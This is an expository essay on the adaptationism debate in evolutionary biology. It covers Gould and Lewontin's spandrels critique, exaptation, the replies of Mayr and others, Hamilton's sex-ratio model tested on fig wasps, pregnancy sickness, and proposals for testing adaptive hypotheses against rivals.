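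In an even more striking case, the clam *Corculum cardissa* uses the pattern to light the algae living under its shell. The clam is flattened from front to back and lies with its rear end facing up, and triangles of translucent mineral on that side let light through the otherwise opaque shell. The pattern occurs throughout the mollusks, and the other species have no such windows, but a biologist who studied only this clam could easily conclude that the pattern evolved to make them.

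Biologists still propose new examples of such byproducts. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* suggests that the scarcity of air spaces inside plants that take in carbon dioxide at night may be one.

### Exaptation

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, introduced the term "exaptation" for a trait that now helps its bearer survive or reproduce but that selection did not build for its present use. Biologists previously had no name for such traits. An exaptation may have begun as an adaptation for a different function or as a byproduct with no function.

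One example comes from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have gaps between them, which make birth easier and may even be essential for it. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have these gaps too. He inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow, rather than evolving to aid birth, and that mammals later made use of them.

A single structure can go through several such changes. Gould and Vrba illustrated this with a history of feathers that they did not vouch for. In it, the first feathers kept small running dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, and later descendants used their feathers to fly. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings for fishing, spreading them over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. The wings are an exaptation for fishing, while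 the inherited habit of spreading them is an adaptation.

Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Since the 1990s, paleontologists have found several feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. These were relatives of birds rather than proven ancestors, but they support the view that feathers came before flight. They do not establish that the first feathers evolved for warmth.

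Gould and Vrba's main example of a trait that may have started as a byproduct was the genitals of the female spotted hyena. The female's clitoris is as large as a male's penis and can become erect, and her fused labia resemble a scrotum. When two hyenas meet after time apart, they sniff each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, concluded in 1972 that the female's organs had evolved for this greeting, and wrote that it was "impossible to think of any other purpose".

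Gould and Vrba proposed another origin. High levels of androgens, the hormones that masculinize the body, can produce a similar change in human girls before birth. Female spotted hyenas are larger than the males and dominant over them. If selection for size and dominance raised the females' androgen levels, the unusual organs might have followed automatically and later become useful in the ceremony. In 1979 Paul Racey and John Skinner found that male and female spotted hyenas had similar androgen levels in their blood. In two other species of the hyena family, females had much lower levels than males and lacked the unusual organs.

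These measurements fit Gould and Vrba's account, but they do not show which trait selection favored first. Gould and Vrba acknowledged that selection for the organs might have raised the hormone levels and made the females large and dominant as a side effect. They objected that Kruuk had never considered the reverse possibility, that the organs were the side effect.

Exaptations seldom stay unchanged, because selection can refine a trait for its new use, as it did with feathers after birds began to fly. Even an excellent fit between a trait and its current use is therefore poor evidence of how the trait began. The vocabulary has lasted, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* describes exaptation, constraint and spandrels as part of textbook evolutionary biology.

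### The dispute over the cathedral

Critics also attacked the image of the spandrels. Architects use "spandrel" mainly for the flat, roughly triangular area between an arch and the rectangular frame around it. Steadman explains in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* that the curved triangles connecting a dome to its supports are pendentives, though people sometimes call these spandrels too. The biologist Alasdair Houston argued for the stricter term, "pendentive", in a single page in *Are the spandrels of San Marco really panglossian pendentives?* (1997).

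The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a more serious objection in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. He argued that the builders could have supported the dome in other ways, such as on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of a square. On this view, they chose pendentives, the triangles under the dome, largely for their appearance, so the pendentives were adaptations.

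Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, replied in 1996 that Dennett's alternatives to pendentives, brackets and squinches, would have worked only for much smaller domes. But he also rejected the idea that pendentives are leftover space. They carry the weight of the dome to its supports, and the heavy masonry behind them keeps the dome from pushing those supports outward.

Gould replied to his critics in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1997. He proposed extending "spandrel" to any space left over by a decision about something else, which would include pendentives. He also said that he and Lewontin had been referring specifically to the number and shape of the triangles. He had already conceded in 1995 that it made sense to fill the spaces with something, if only to keep out the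 rain.

This reply works for the number and shape of the triangles, but it does not show that the masonry in them is a byproduct, since Mark had shown that the masonry helps hold the building up. Gould's biological example in the same paper is stronger. Many snails grow by winding a tube around an axis, which leaves a hollow space down the middle. A few species keep their eggs in this space, but it also occurs in snails that do not use it.

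Steadman rightly calls the argument over medieval engineering tangential to the biology, but it does show that something can be wrongly called a byproduct. Whether something is a byproduct depends on whether it could have been built another way, and the answer may differ between a structure and its shape.

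## The adaptationist reply that inventing a hypothesis is not testing it

Most defenders of adaptive explanation agreed that evolution involves chance, side effects and structures co-opted for new uses, but they objected to the word "story". They said that every science starts with inventing hypotheses, and that Gould and Lewontin had treated this first step as if it were the whole procedure.

### Where a hypothesis comes from

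Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the ring for other reasons, such as the fact that replacing any one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound, as it should if the six carbon atoms form a symmetrical ring.

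A biologist who notices a trait and thinks up a benefit for it has formed a hypothesis but not yet tested it. Queller remarked that "storytelling" was Gould and Lewontin's term for what scientists usually call hypothesis generation.

The fact that prompted a hypothesis is poor evidence for it, because its inventor would have discarded any idea that did not fit. But a hypothesis usually has other consequences that can be tested. Barash's explanation of his bluebirds, for example, also had implications for how males would react if they first met a stuffed rival after the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin proposed testing this, so they too accepted that a hypothesis made to fit one fact can be tested against others. Those other facts can include century-old museum measurements, if the inventor of the hypothesis did not use them.

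### Mayr's defense

Ernst Mayr, one of the architects of modern evolutionary theory, worked at Harvard, like Gould and Lewontin. Both commented on a draft of his reply, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr 1983), in which he called their attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified". He agreed that it was absurd to cut an organism into ever smaller pieces and look for the purpose of each, and that nearly all evolutionists had underestimated chance. He also listed constraints of his own. For example, the ancestor of insects and crabs acquired an external skeleton, and its descendants have had to molt and stay fairly small ever since.

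Mayr blamed these faults on careless practice. He thought that few living biologists believed every trait was optimal, and that the most absurd claims were generations old. This is a fair reply in the case of Wallace's 1899 remarks on snails, but Barash's study was only three years old when Gould and Lewontin criticized it.

Mayr's main argument for the adaptationist program was that it leads to discoveries. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, and the question helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr doubted that physiologists would know what the thymus, spleen, pituitary and pineal do if nobody had asked what they were for. But these discoveries are about how bodies work now. A physiologist can learn what the spleen does without learning whether selection favored it for doing that.

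Gould and Lewontin mocked the habit of trying a second adaptive argument when the first one fails. Mayr answered that physicists and chemists also try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate tested the sun, the stars, magnetism, smell and other possibilities, and nobody accused them of storytelling. The comparison is limited because birds must have some way of finding their way home, whereas a trait such as the chin may have no function.

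Mayr's model of a good test was Robert Traub's 1980 study of fleas, whose bristles and spines vary greatly. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kinds of mammal or bird have often evolved similar bristles, apparently to suit the host's hair or feathers. Traub reported that he could glance at an unfamiliar flea and correctly describe features of its host. He could easily have been wrong about a new species, so his success is good evidence that the bristles are adapted to the host.

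Mayr was less strict about failed predictions. If the expected match between trait and surroundings did not appear in other species, he allowed biologists to conclude either that selection had not produced the trait or that the other species had adapted in a different way. A biologist who can always choose the second conclusion will never have to give up an adaptive hypothesis. To prevent this, the biologist would have to specify the other ways of adapting in advance and then look for them.

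### Selection as the default

Mayr also argued that biologists must first try to explain a trait by selection, and should attribute it to chance only tentatively, after every such attempt has failed. He reasoned that almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance, but that probably nobody can ever prove that one did. A biologist can, however, make selection a probable explanation by showing that it would favor the trait.

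This does little harm as advice on the order of work, because a biologist has to start somewhere and a functional hypothesis often suggests an experiment. But it has several problems as a rule about what to believe.

Mayr wanted biologists to work through the possible adaptive explanations before settling on chance, but he didn't say when to stop, and Gould and Lewontin had complained that the supply of such explanations never runs out. Repeated attempts also produce false successes. Suppose a trait has no function, and each wrong hypothesis has a 5 percent chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, a biologist who tries 14 hypotheses is more likely than not to find at least one that passes.

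Mayr's way of showing that selection probably produced a trait also has the problem of the fox in the snow, since a benefit today does not show that selection favored the trait in the past.

Chance is also easier to test than Mayr allowed. Von Cramon-Taubadel and her colleagues tested drift as an explanation for the human skull and jaw as a whole, and rejected it. Biologists can therefore treat drift as a hypothesis from the outset instead of reserving it for what other hypotheses fail to explain.

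Byproducts are hard to classify as results of either selection or chance. Mayr counted them under selection. He wrote that even if selection never favored the human chin itself, the chin is indirectly a result of selection, because selection acted on the two growing regions that meet there. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) went further, arguing that biologists must explain constraints themselves by adaptation unless the constraints are not biological. This may be right about where constraints come from, but to ask what the chin is for is to ask whether selection favored chins, and the answer can be no even if selection shaped everything around them.

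### What an optimality model tests

The British biologist John Maynard Smith had answered a related charge against optimality models in his 1978 review "Optimization Theory in Evolution". An optimality model calculates which of an animal's options would leave it the most descendants. Critics said that biologists who built such models assumed nature always produces the best solution, then adjusted the model until the animal looked perfect.

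Maynard Smith replied that the models were meant to test the assumptions a biologist must state to build them, not whether nature optimizes. These assumptions cover what the animal could do, what it would gain or lose by each choice, and what limits it faces, including how the trait is inherited. Suppose a model assumes that a bird gathers food as fast as it can, but real birds feed more slowly. The biologist may have forgotten that birds must also watch for hawks. That is a new claim about what a bird loses by feeding fast, and it implies that the birds should feed faster where there are no hawks.

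A drawback of the reply is that if biologists blame every misfit on the assumptions, no result can count against the idea that selection optimizes, so they cannot cite their successful models as tests of that idea. In *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober later proposed a way to test it directly. Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies to a biologist who responds to a misfit by adding hawks to the model and stops there, but not to one who goes on to compare places with and without hawks.

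### Hamilton's sex ratio

The standard example of a model that gives exact numbers concerns the ratio of sons to daughters. Ronald Fisher had explained why most animals produce the two sexes in roughly equal numbers. Every animal has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears.

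Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, pointed out that this argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. In many tiny wasps and mites, including the jewel wasp, the young mate where they grew up, so a mother's extra sons mostly compete with their brothers.

Hamilton imagined n mothers who lay equal numbers of eggs on the same patch, such as the body of one host insect. The offspring mate at random within the patch. Each daughter mates once and then flies off to find a new patch. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilize.

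Suppose one mother makes a fraction x of her brood male, and each of the others makes a fraction y male. For each egg she lays, she has 1 − x daughters. In the same units, the patch contains T = x + (n − 1)y males and n − T females, and her sons get a share x/T of the matings. Her success is

W = (1 − x) + (x/T)(n − T) = 1 − 2x + nx/T.

Hamilton was looking for an "unbeatable" ratio, meaning that when everyone uses it, no mother can do better by changing. At that point x = y and the slope of W is zero, which gives

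y = (n − 1)/(2n).

Two mothers should each produce 25 percent sons, and four should each produce 37.5 percent. As the number of mothers grows, the figure approaches Fisher's 50 percent. For a single mother, the predicted figure is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

An example with two mothers who lay 100 eggs each shows why 25 percent sons is the best choice. If both produce 25 sons, each has 75 daughters and her sons fertilize half of the 150 females, so her daughters and her sons' mates total 150. If one mother switches to 50 sons, she has only 50 daughters and her sons fertilize two-thirds of the 125 females, for a total of about 133. If she switches to 10 sons instead, her total is about 137.

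Some biologists had explained female-heavy broods differently. One male can fertilize many females, so a species might produce few males to multiply faster. On that view, males should be scarce wherever each male has several mates. Hamilton compared bark beetles with different mating habits. Males are rare in species that mate before leaving the place where they grew up, and one survey of such a species found 21 males among 196 beetles. In other species, the male flies to a new tree and attracts up to eight females. These species generally produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, though many of the males probably never mate. This favors Hamilton's explanation, since having many mates does not make males scarce unless brothers also compete. At least one species did not fit, because it produced too many females even though fewer than 1 percent of them had mated before leaving home.

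### How well the wasps fit

Biologists have tested the formula most extensively on the wasps that pollinate figs. One or more mothers crawl into a fig and lay their eggs, and the young mate inside it. The mothers usually die there, so researchers can count them. According to *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*, typical broods are about 10 percent male with one mother, 25 percent with two and 40 percent with four.

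The formula needs a correction for fig wasps, even though these figures appear to support it strongly. Male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. She should therefore produce even fewer sons. If every fig had two mothers, the corrected formula would predict about 21 percent sons.

Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared the corrected formula with 36 data sets from 25 species. The general pattern matched the formula very well. Broods were mostly female, and the share of males was lower with two mothers than with one in only two of 33 data sets. The exact proportions matched less closely. On average, the share of males was below the prediction by 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 points with three. With three mothers,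 17 of 20 species fell below the prediction, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The theory predicts hardly anything for single mothers, because "just enough" sons must include enough males to cut a way out of the fig, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. In one species, a lone male succeeds 63 percent of the time and four males 89 percent. The average of 12 percent sons in single-mother broods therefore doesn't confirm the model or count against it.

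The way broods change with crowding also has a simpler explanation. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed mothers of five species with ether after they had been laying for an hour. About two-thirds of the eggs laid by then were male, compared with 14 to 21 percent over a mother's whole life. Mothers lay most of their sons first. When several share a fig, each lays fewer eggs and stops before she has produced all her daughters, so the brood has a higher proportion of males even if no mother responds to the others.

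This cannot be the whole explanation. In 13 species, mothers who shared a fig laid more sons each than lone mothers, and stopping early cannot add sons. In two species, researchers put several wasps in a fig but let only one produce young, by cutting off the others' egg-laying organs or sterilizing them with radiation. The remaining mother laid more sons than she would have alone.

Greeff and Kjellberg concluded that selection explains the shortage of males but that the evidence for precise adjustment is weak. The relative benefits support this conclusion. A lone mother who lays 10 sons and 90 daughters sends out 80 percent more daughters than one who lays 50 of each, but a mother gains far less by adjusting precisely to the number of other mothers. Laying sons first may itself be an adaptation, since it produces roughly suitable broods in many situations. It occurs in three groups of fig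 wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago.

Greeff and Kjellberg's review also bears on Gould and Lewontin's complaint. They discussed eleven possible reasons why broods contain too few males, such as fights between mothers or higher death rates among sons, and could dismiss only four as unlikely. A defender of the formula therefore has plenty of excuses to choose from, but each is a claim about wasps that somebody could check, for example by counting dead larvae or using DNA to identify which mother laid which eggs.

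Other wasps depart from the formula much further. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) reports that a lone *Melittobia* mother produces about 2 percent sons, and that the figure hardly changes when other mothers join her. Hamilton's formula gives 43 percent for seven mothers. In *Sclerodermus*, groups of mothers produce only about 7 percent sons. The paper added cooperation to the model. If females help each other, for instance by overpowering a host together, daughters become more valuable and mothers should produce more of them. This moved the prediction in the right direction but left a large gap. For *Sclerodermus*, *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a few dominant mothers also produce most of the sons and suppress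 those of the others.

Hamilton's model is therefore not a just-so story, because it made a definite prediction that could fail, and in some species the prediction failed badly. Biologists then looked for another adaptive explanation, as Gould and Lewontin said they would, but they also calculated what the new explanation implied and reported that it did not fully account for the findings.

### Pregnancy sickness

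Few human traits allow predictions as exact as these. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that adaptive hypotheses about human traits are useful because they help researchers decide where to look for undiscovered facts. Cosmides added in a 2001 interview that nobody criticizes physicists for explaining a known fact, such as that stars shine.

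Her example was the nausea of early pregnancy. One hypothesis is that nausea is an adaptation that protects the embryo by making the mother avoid dangerous food. If so, it should be worst while the embryo's organs are forming, and the mother should be most disgusted by the foods most likely to do harm. The rival hypothesis is that nausea is a byproduct of the hormones of pregnancy. If so, it should rise and fall with those hormones, and there is no particular reason for dangerous foods to trigger it more than others.

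In 2000 the biologists Samuel Flaxman and Paul Sherman reviewed the evidence on morning sickness and found that it is worst at about the time when the embryo's organs form, and that women who have it miscarry less often. Both findings fit the hypothesis that nausea is protective, but they are only weak evidence against the rival hypothesis that it is a by-product of pregnancy hormones. Some of these hormones also peak early, and a failing pregnancy may produce less of them, which would link miscarriage to a lack of nausea even if nausea has no protective effect.

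The foods that pregnant women avoid are more informative. Margie Profet, who developed the protection hypothesis in 1988, had emphasized the natural poisons in plants. Many pregnant women turned against coffee and strong-tasting vegetables, but the strongest aversions were to meat, fish, poultry and eggs. Flaxman and Sherman therefore gave more weight to the germs and parasites in animal foods, which would have been a serious danger before refrigeration. When Cosmides described the hypothesis in 2001, she mentioned both germs and plant poisons.

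Flaxman and Sherman also tested the revised hypothesis on different evidence, so they did more than replace one story with another. They found 27 traditional societies for which anthropologists had recorded whether pregnant women became sick. In seven of them, women apparently did not, and these societies were less likely than the other 20 to have animal products among their staple foods. This supports the revised hypothesis only modestly, because seven is a small number and an anthropologist may not have heard about nausea that did occur.

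In 2023 Marlena Fejzo and her colleagues reported that GDF15, a hormone that comes mainly from the fetus and placenta during pregnancy, contributes to the sickness, and that women with low levels beforehand are at greater risk. This does not settle whether the sickness is protective, because a protective response would also need a chemical trigger. Cosmides was right that the two hypotheses make different predictions, but the data so far favor protection only moderately.

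### Good explanations and bad ones

The philosopher Harmon Holcomb thought critics were asking for the wrong kind of proof. In 1996 he defended evolutionary psychology using inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its competitors do. Detectives and geologists reason this way about events they did not witness. Holcomb argued that comparisons between species and controlled studies of living people could support an adaptive hypothesis well enough that it would be reasonable to call it true.

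This is a sensible account of how anyone learns about the past, but it depends on which competing hypotheses a researcher considers. If they all propose adaptations, the best of them may still be false. Results can also weaken later. Holcomb's example of success was research by Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill on whether people prefer mates with symmetrical bodies. Later reviews of research on bodily symmetry found signs that journals had favored positive results.

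The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) turned the charge against the critics in *Just So Stories Are (Bad) Explanations. Functions Are Much Better Explanations*. He was responding to a *New Yorker* article in which Anthony Gottlieb accused evolutionary psychologists of storytelling. Gottlieb had offered his own explanation of why women, unlike female chimpanzees, have no visible swelling when they are fertile. He suggested that swellings became too great a disadvantage once our ancestors walked upright, partly because they made walking harder.

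Kurzban pointed out that this is an adaptive story too, and showed how one might test it. Orangutans also lack the swellings, so one could ask whether they walk upright more than chimpanzees do, which he doubted. And if signaling fertility was still useful, a change of color would have signaled it without getting in the way.

Kurzban argued that Kipling's tales are bad explanations because they conflict with what we know about how animals get their traits and almost never lead to a prediction. A claim about function is better because it implies that the trait should have features suited to that function, which researchers can look for in living animals. He concluded that Gottlieb's explanation and the ones Gottlieb attacked were all stories as well as hypotheses, and that the task was to find out which were good. His complaint about a double standard is fair. It doesn't excuse an untested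 adaptive claim, but critics who propose a byproduct instead need to provide evidence for it too.

Queller parodied the style of the 1979 paper in a deliberately outrageous piece full of dog jokes and digs at Gould and Lewontin's Marxism. He complained that they had introduced the insult "Panglossian" through a discussion of architecture so that readers would accept it before they saw whom it was aimed at. He also argued that Pangloss belongs on their side rather than the adaptationists', because he explains syphilis as a consequence of obtaining chocolate, which is much closer to a byproduct explanation than to an adaptive one.

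Queller admitted at the end of his critique that his own jokes might mislead readers, and said that was the point. His criticism explains some of the spandrels paper's influence, but it does not address the paper's complaint that the bluebird study lacked a control.

He partly conceded that kind of complaint. He compared the sociobiology of the 1970s to a gold rush, in which researchers were so busy staking claims that they sometimes put off careful testing. He thought that much of their work had since proved sound, and that biologists now paid more attention to non-adaptive explanations, perhaps partly because of Gould and Lewontin. Many papers that cited them discussed such explanations and gave reasons why they did not work in the case at hand.

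Neither Queller nor Mayr counted how many adaptive claims biologists had seriously tested. Their reply shows that biologists can test adaptive hypotheses, but not that they tested any particular one.

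## The view that adaptive hypotheses must be tested against rivals

Mayr wanted biologists to try every adaptive explanation before settling for chance, while Williams wanted them to treat an effect as accidental unless they had clear evidence of design. Each rule favors one side whenever the evidence is poor. Another view is that neither side deserves this advantage. Orzack and Sober held that an explanation by selection has no precedence over its rivals, and that if two explanations fit the data equally well, biologists need more data. On this view, an observation supports an adaptive hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under a specific rival.

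### Comparing likelihoods

In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable an observation would be if the hypothesis were true, not how probable the hypothesis itself is. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by its rival's. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more strongly the observation favors one of them.

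In the bluebird study, Barash proposed that a male stops attacking strangers once no rival can father the brood. The alternative hypothesis was that his males had grown used to the stuffed bird. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks would decline over three showings with probability 0.8 under either hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the decline Barash saw does not support his explanation over habituation, even though he expected it.

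The missing control would show males the model for the first time after the eggs are laid. Suppose such a male stays calm with probability 0.9 if Barash was right and 0.3 if habituation was the cause. Each calm male then favors Barash, with a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each male that attacks favors habituation, with a ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. If the males behave independently, the ratios multiply, so eight calm males and two attackers would give 3⁸/7², or about 134 to 1 for Barash.

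Five calm males and five attackers would favor habituation by about 69 to 1, because five attackers out of ten would be very improbable under Barash's explanation but fairly ordinary under habituation. A biologist who asked only whether the result was consistent with Barash's explanation might have missed this, since half the males did what he predicted.

The calculation also shows how a default affects the conclusion. Suppose a skeptic starts out thinking habituation ten times as probable as Barash's explanation. After the result of 134 to 1, the skeptic should think Barash's explanation about 13 times as probable as habituation. Someone who started out thinking Barash's explanation ten times as probable should now think it 1,340 times as probable. They still differ in confidence, but they agree on which explanation is better. With Barash's original data the ratio was 1, so neither would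 have changed their mind.

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses put into it. Suppose that selection favored a hormonal change at this stage because it made males better at feeding chicks, and that calmness toward strangers was a side effect. New males would then be calm too. The control would count heavily against habituation but would not distinguish Barash's explanation from this one.

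### When stories are cheap

Barash gathered data after thinking of his explanation, or could have. But often the only evidence for an adaptive story is the trait that prompted it. How strongly the trait supports the story depends on how many other stories the biologist could have told to explain it.

Suppose a biologist can think of 20 stories, all false, and each has a 0.2 chance of fitting an arbitrary trait. If the stories are independent, the chance that none fits is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so at least one fits about 99 percent of the time. On average, four fit.

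If the trait really is an adaptation, and the true story is on the biologist's list and certain to fit, the biologist will find a fitting story 100 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if the trait is not an adaptation. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so finding a story that fits is almost no evidence that the trait is an adaptation. If the biologist had committed to a single story before looking at the trait, the ratio would have been 1/0.2, or 5.

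Testing against more facts quickly reduces the chance that a false story fits them all by luck. If a false story has a 0.2 chance of fitting each new fact by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such stories fits two independent facts is about 56 percent. For three facts, it is about 15 percent.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and real stories are not independent. If all 20 were variations on one idea and succeeded or failed together, the chance of a fit would be only 20 percent. But people also adjust their stories to suit the trait, which makes a lucky fit more likely.

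### Three kinds of adaptationism

These comparisons concern one trait at a time, but much of the debate over adaptationism is about selection in general. Godfrey-Smith (2001) argued in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* that the two sides had been mixing up three claims.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and ubiquitous, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that one can largely predict the outcome of evolution by looking at selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for adaptation and good design when studying an organism, whatever the organism turns out to be like.

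None of these implies another. Someone could think that selection is rare and weak and still be an explanatory adaptationist, as long as they also think that only selection can produce an eye. Godfrey-Smith suspected that Dawkins held roughly this combination. Dawkins was untroubled by the geneticist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, according to which most molecular genetic variation results from mutation and drift. If selection explains only 1 percent of molecular change, a person with Dawkins's interests can reply that this is the 1 percent that matters. Williams had a high opinion of selection but a strict rule for invoking it, so he may have been an empirical adaptationist without being a methodological one.

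Gould and Lewontin challenge empirical adaptationism by listing causes other than selection, and methodological adaptationism by arguing that looking for adaptations leads biologists into bad habits. According to Godfrey-Smith, one of their main aims was to stop the first from being used to justify the second. Looking for a selective explanation first makes sense if selection explains nearly everything, but otherwise the practice needs another defense. They say little about explanatory adaptationism, which helps explain much of the frustration in the debate. Lewontin complained that Dawkins ignored fifty years of work on other evolutionary forces, while Dawkins could say that those forces operated only in "the boring parts of evolution". Godfrey-Smith thought Lewontin was partly right to be annoyed, because Dawkins sometimes went further and wrote as if design were everywhere.

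Each claim needs a different kind of support. Research on organisms can test the empirical claim. Advice about method can be defended by the method's record, as Mayr did when he credited the search for functions with the advances of physiology. Lewontin answered that a method may suit a young science and later stop being useful. The record can also mislead if biologists apply the method only to traits such as foraging, where they already expect it to work, and then cite its success as a reason to apply it everywhere.

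The explanatory claim is the hardest to assess. People find eyes more impressive than toenails, but both evolved, and it is not obvious why that difference should matter to a biologist. Kimura objected that a true theory of neutral genes has value even if those genes have nothing to do with adaptation. Godfrey-Smith accepted that explaining design matters a great deal for arguments about whether living things need a designer, but he thought this reflected biology's place in the wider culture and did not make selection any more powerful in shaping organisms.

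### Whether there is only one kind

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick accepts that the three claims are logically independent but argues that in practice the other two depend on the explanatory one for their justification. Her argument is a dilemma that relies on "Why did this trait evolve?" being many questions in one. Selection may completely explain why the trait evolved rather than the other variants in the population. But it cannot explain why the trait evolved rather than some form that never appeared, perhaps because the animal's development could not produce it, since selection had no such form to work on.

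A structuralist, who explains organic form mainly by the kinds of variation that development permits, can agree with an empirical adaptationist who claims only to have answered the question about available variants. That claim may be true, but it is too modest to be what people were arguing about. An adaptationist who claims to have explained the trait as such has decided that the other questions are secondary, which is explanatory adaptationism.

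Selection on small variations may explain each particular limb or fin, for example. But studying them one at a time would miss a broader pattern: vertebrates have many kinds of fins and limbs, yet the change from fins to limbs happened only once. Some developmental biologists explain this by the networks of genes that control growth, whose outer parts are easy to modify but whose core is not.

Novick treats methods in the same way. A method is good for some purpose, and looking for functions may be a good way to find adaptations. But calling it the best way to begin evolutionary research implies that the main purpose of such research is to find adaptations. Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin fits this diagnosis well. He told them that all their alternatives were ultimately based on selection and so belonged to the adaptationist program, which is a strange answer unless selection is the only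 part of the explanation that matters.

Novick concedes that this could look like a dispute over who deserves the name "adaptationist", and to some extent it is. A biologist who believes that selection alone accurately predicts most traits has made a bold claim about nature, even if a structuralist could accept it. Her argument is more convincing as a warning about the phrase "selection explains this trait", which leaves out what the trait is being compared with. She recommends abolishing explanatory adaptationism without replacing it. None of this counts against any particular adaptive hypothesis, since one can ask whether selection favored chins without thinking that the answer is the most important thing to know about them.

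### A test across many traits

Orzack and Sober wanted to settle the empirical claim by counting traits. They pointed out that biologists who call a trait adaptive may mean that selection played some part in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, or that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. Most biologists would accept the first claim for most traits. Orzack and Sober defined adaptationism as the view that the third is true of most traits above the molecular level.

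Their test uses a model that includes selection but omits drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. If the model's predictions fit the data so well that adding the other factors would not noticeably improve the fit, selection is sufficient.

They required a model's predictions to match the observed numbers. If a model predicts that 25 percent of a brood should be male, finding that broods are mostly female shows that selection pushed in the predicted direction, but broods with 10 or 40 percent males would show the same thing. They also required individuals to match the prediction, because a population can average 25 percent males while half its mothers produce 10 percent and the other half 40.

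Biologists also have to say in advance how far results must differ from a prediction to count as a failure. Otherwise, people can judge the same results differently, as happened with Werren's data on jewel wasps. One book said that the wasps met the predictions with "incredible precision", while another author saw a great deal of scatter.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish the strongest claim from the weaker ones. One concerned a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering closely matched the model's prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly in their mix. The same model failed in Michigan. The other set, to which Orzack had contributed, examined sex ratios in 12 strains of jewel wasp, each descended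 from a single female. The models got the direction right for most strains but the numbers wrong, and they fitted some strains better than others. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important for the jewel wasp's sex ratios, but not that the ratios were optimal.

They thought 40 or 50 studies of this quality would be enough, and hoped biologists might reach that number in about ten years. If 45 out of 50 found an optimal trait, they would regard adaptationism as correct. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, noted that 28 years later nobody had carried out the test.

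### Objections to the count

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher objected that the scoring was biased. Under Orzack and Sober's main rule, a selection-only model that fits the data counts as a success for adaptationism, even if a drift-only model would fit just as well. The bluebird study had the same fault. Orzack and Sober had said elsewhere in their paper that such ties call for more evidence, but their rule did not require it. Godfrey-Smith suggested comparing models of similar complexity instead. One model might describe only selection, while another might include drift or the way the body grows, alongside selection or instead of it. Adaptationism would be supported if the selection-only models usually fitted best.

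Brandon and Rausher also asked how far back a model should go. Suppose a population has three versions of a trait, and chance eliminates the best one while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second-best through the population. A biologist whose model begins after the loss will find that selection explains everything, while one whose model begins earlier will find that drift was essential. They proposed starting at the point when all the relevant variants exist.

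Zhang accepted this for single traits but argued that it invalidates the count. By 2003, some *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. A model of that change covers less than two decades. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, has eyes suited to a narrow band of light, and a model of their evolution would have to cover about 200 million years. Orzack and Sober would count each model as one result. Weighting the models by time would not help, because that assumes selection acts with the same strength throughout.

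A count also needs a representative sample, but the population to be sampled is hard to define. Biologists would have to decide whether the eyes of different species are one trait or thousands, and many features of organisms have never been singled out as traits. A sample of only the traits biologists have already studied would partly reflect what they found interesting and could get funding to study.

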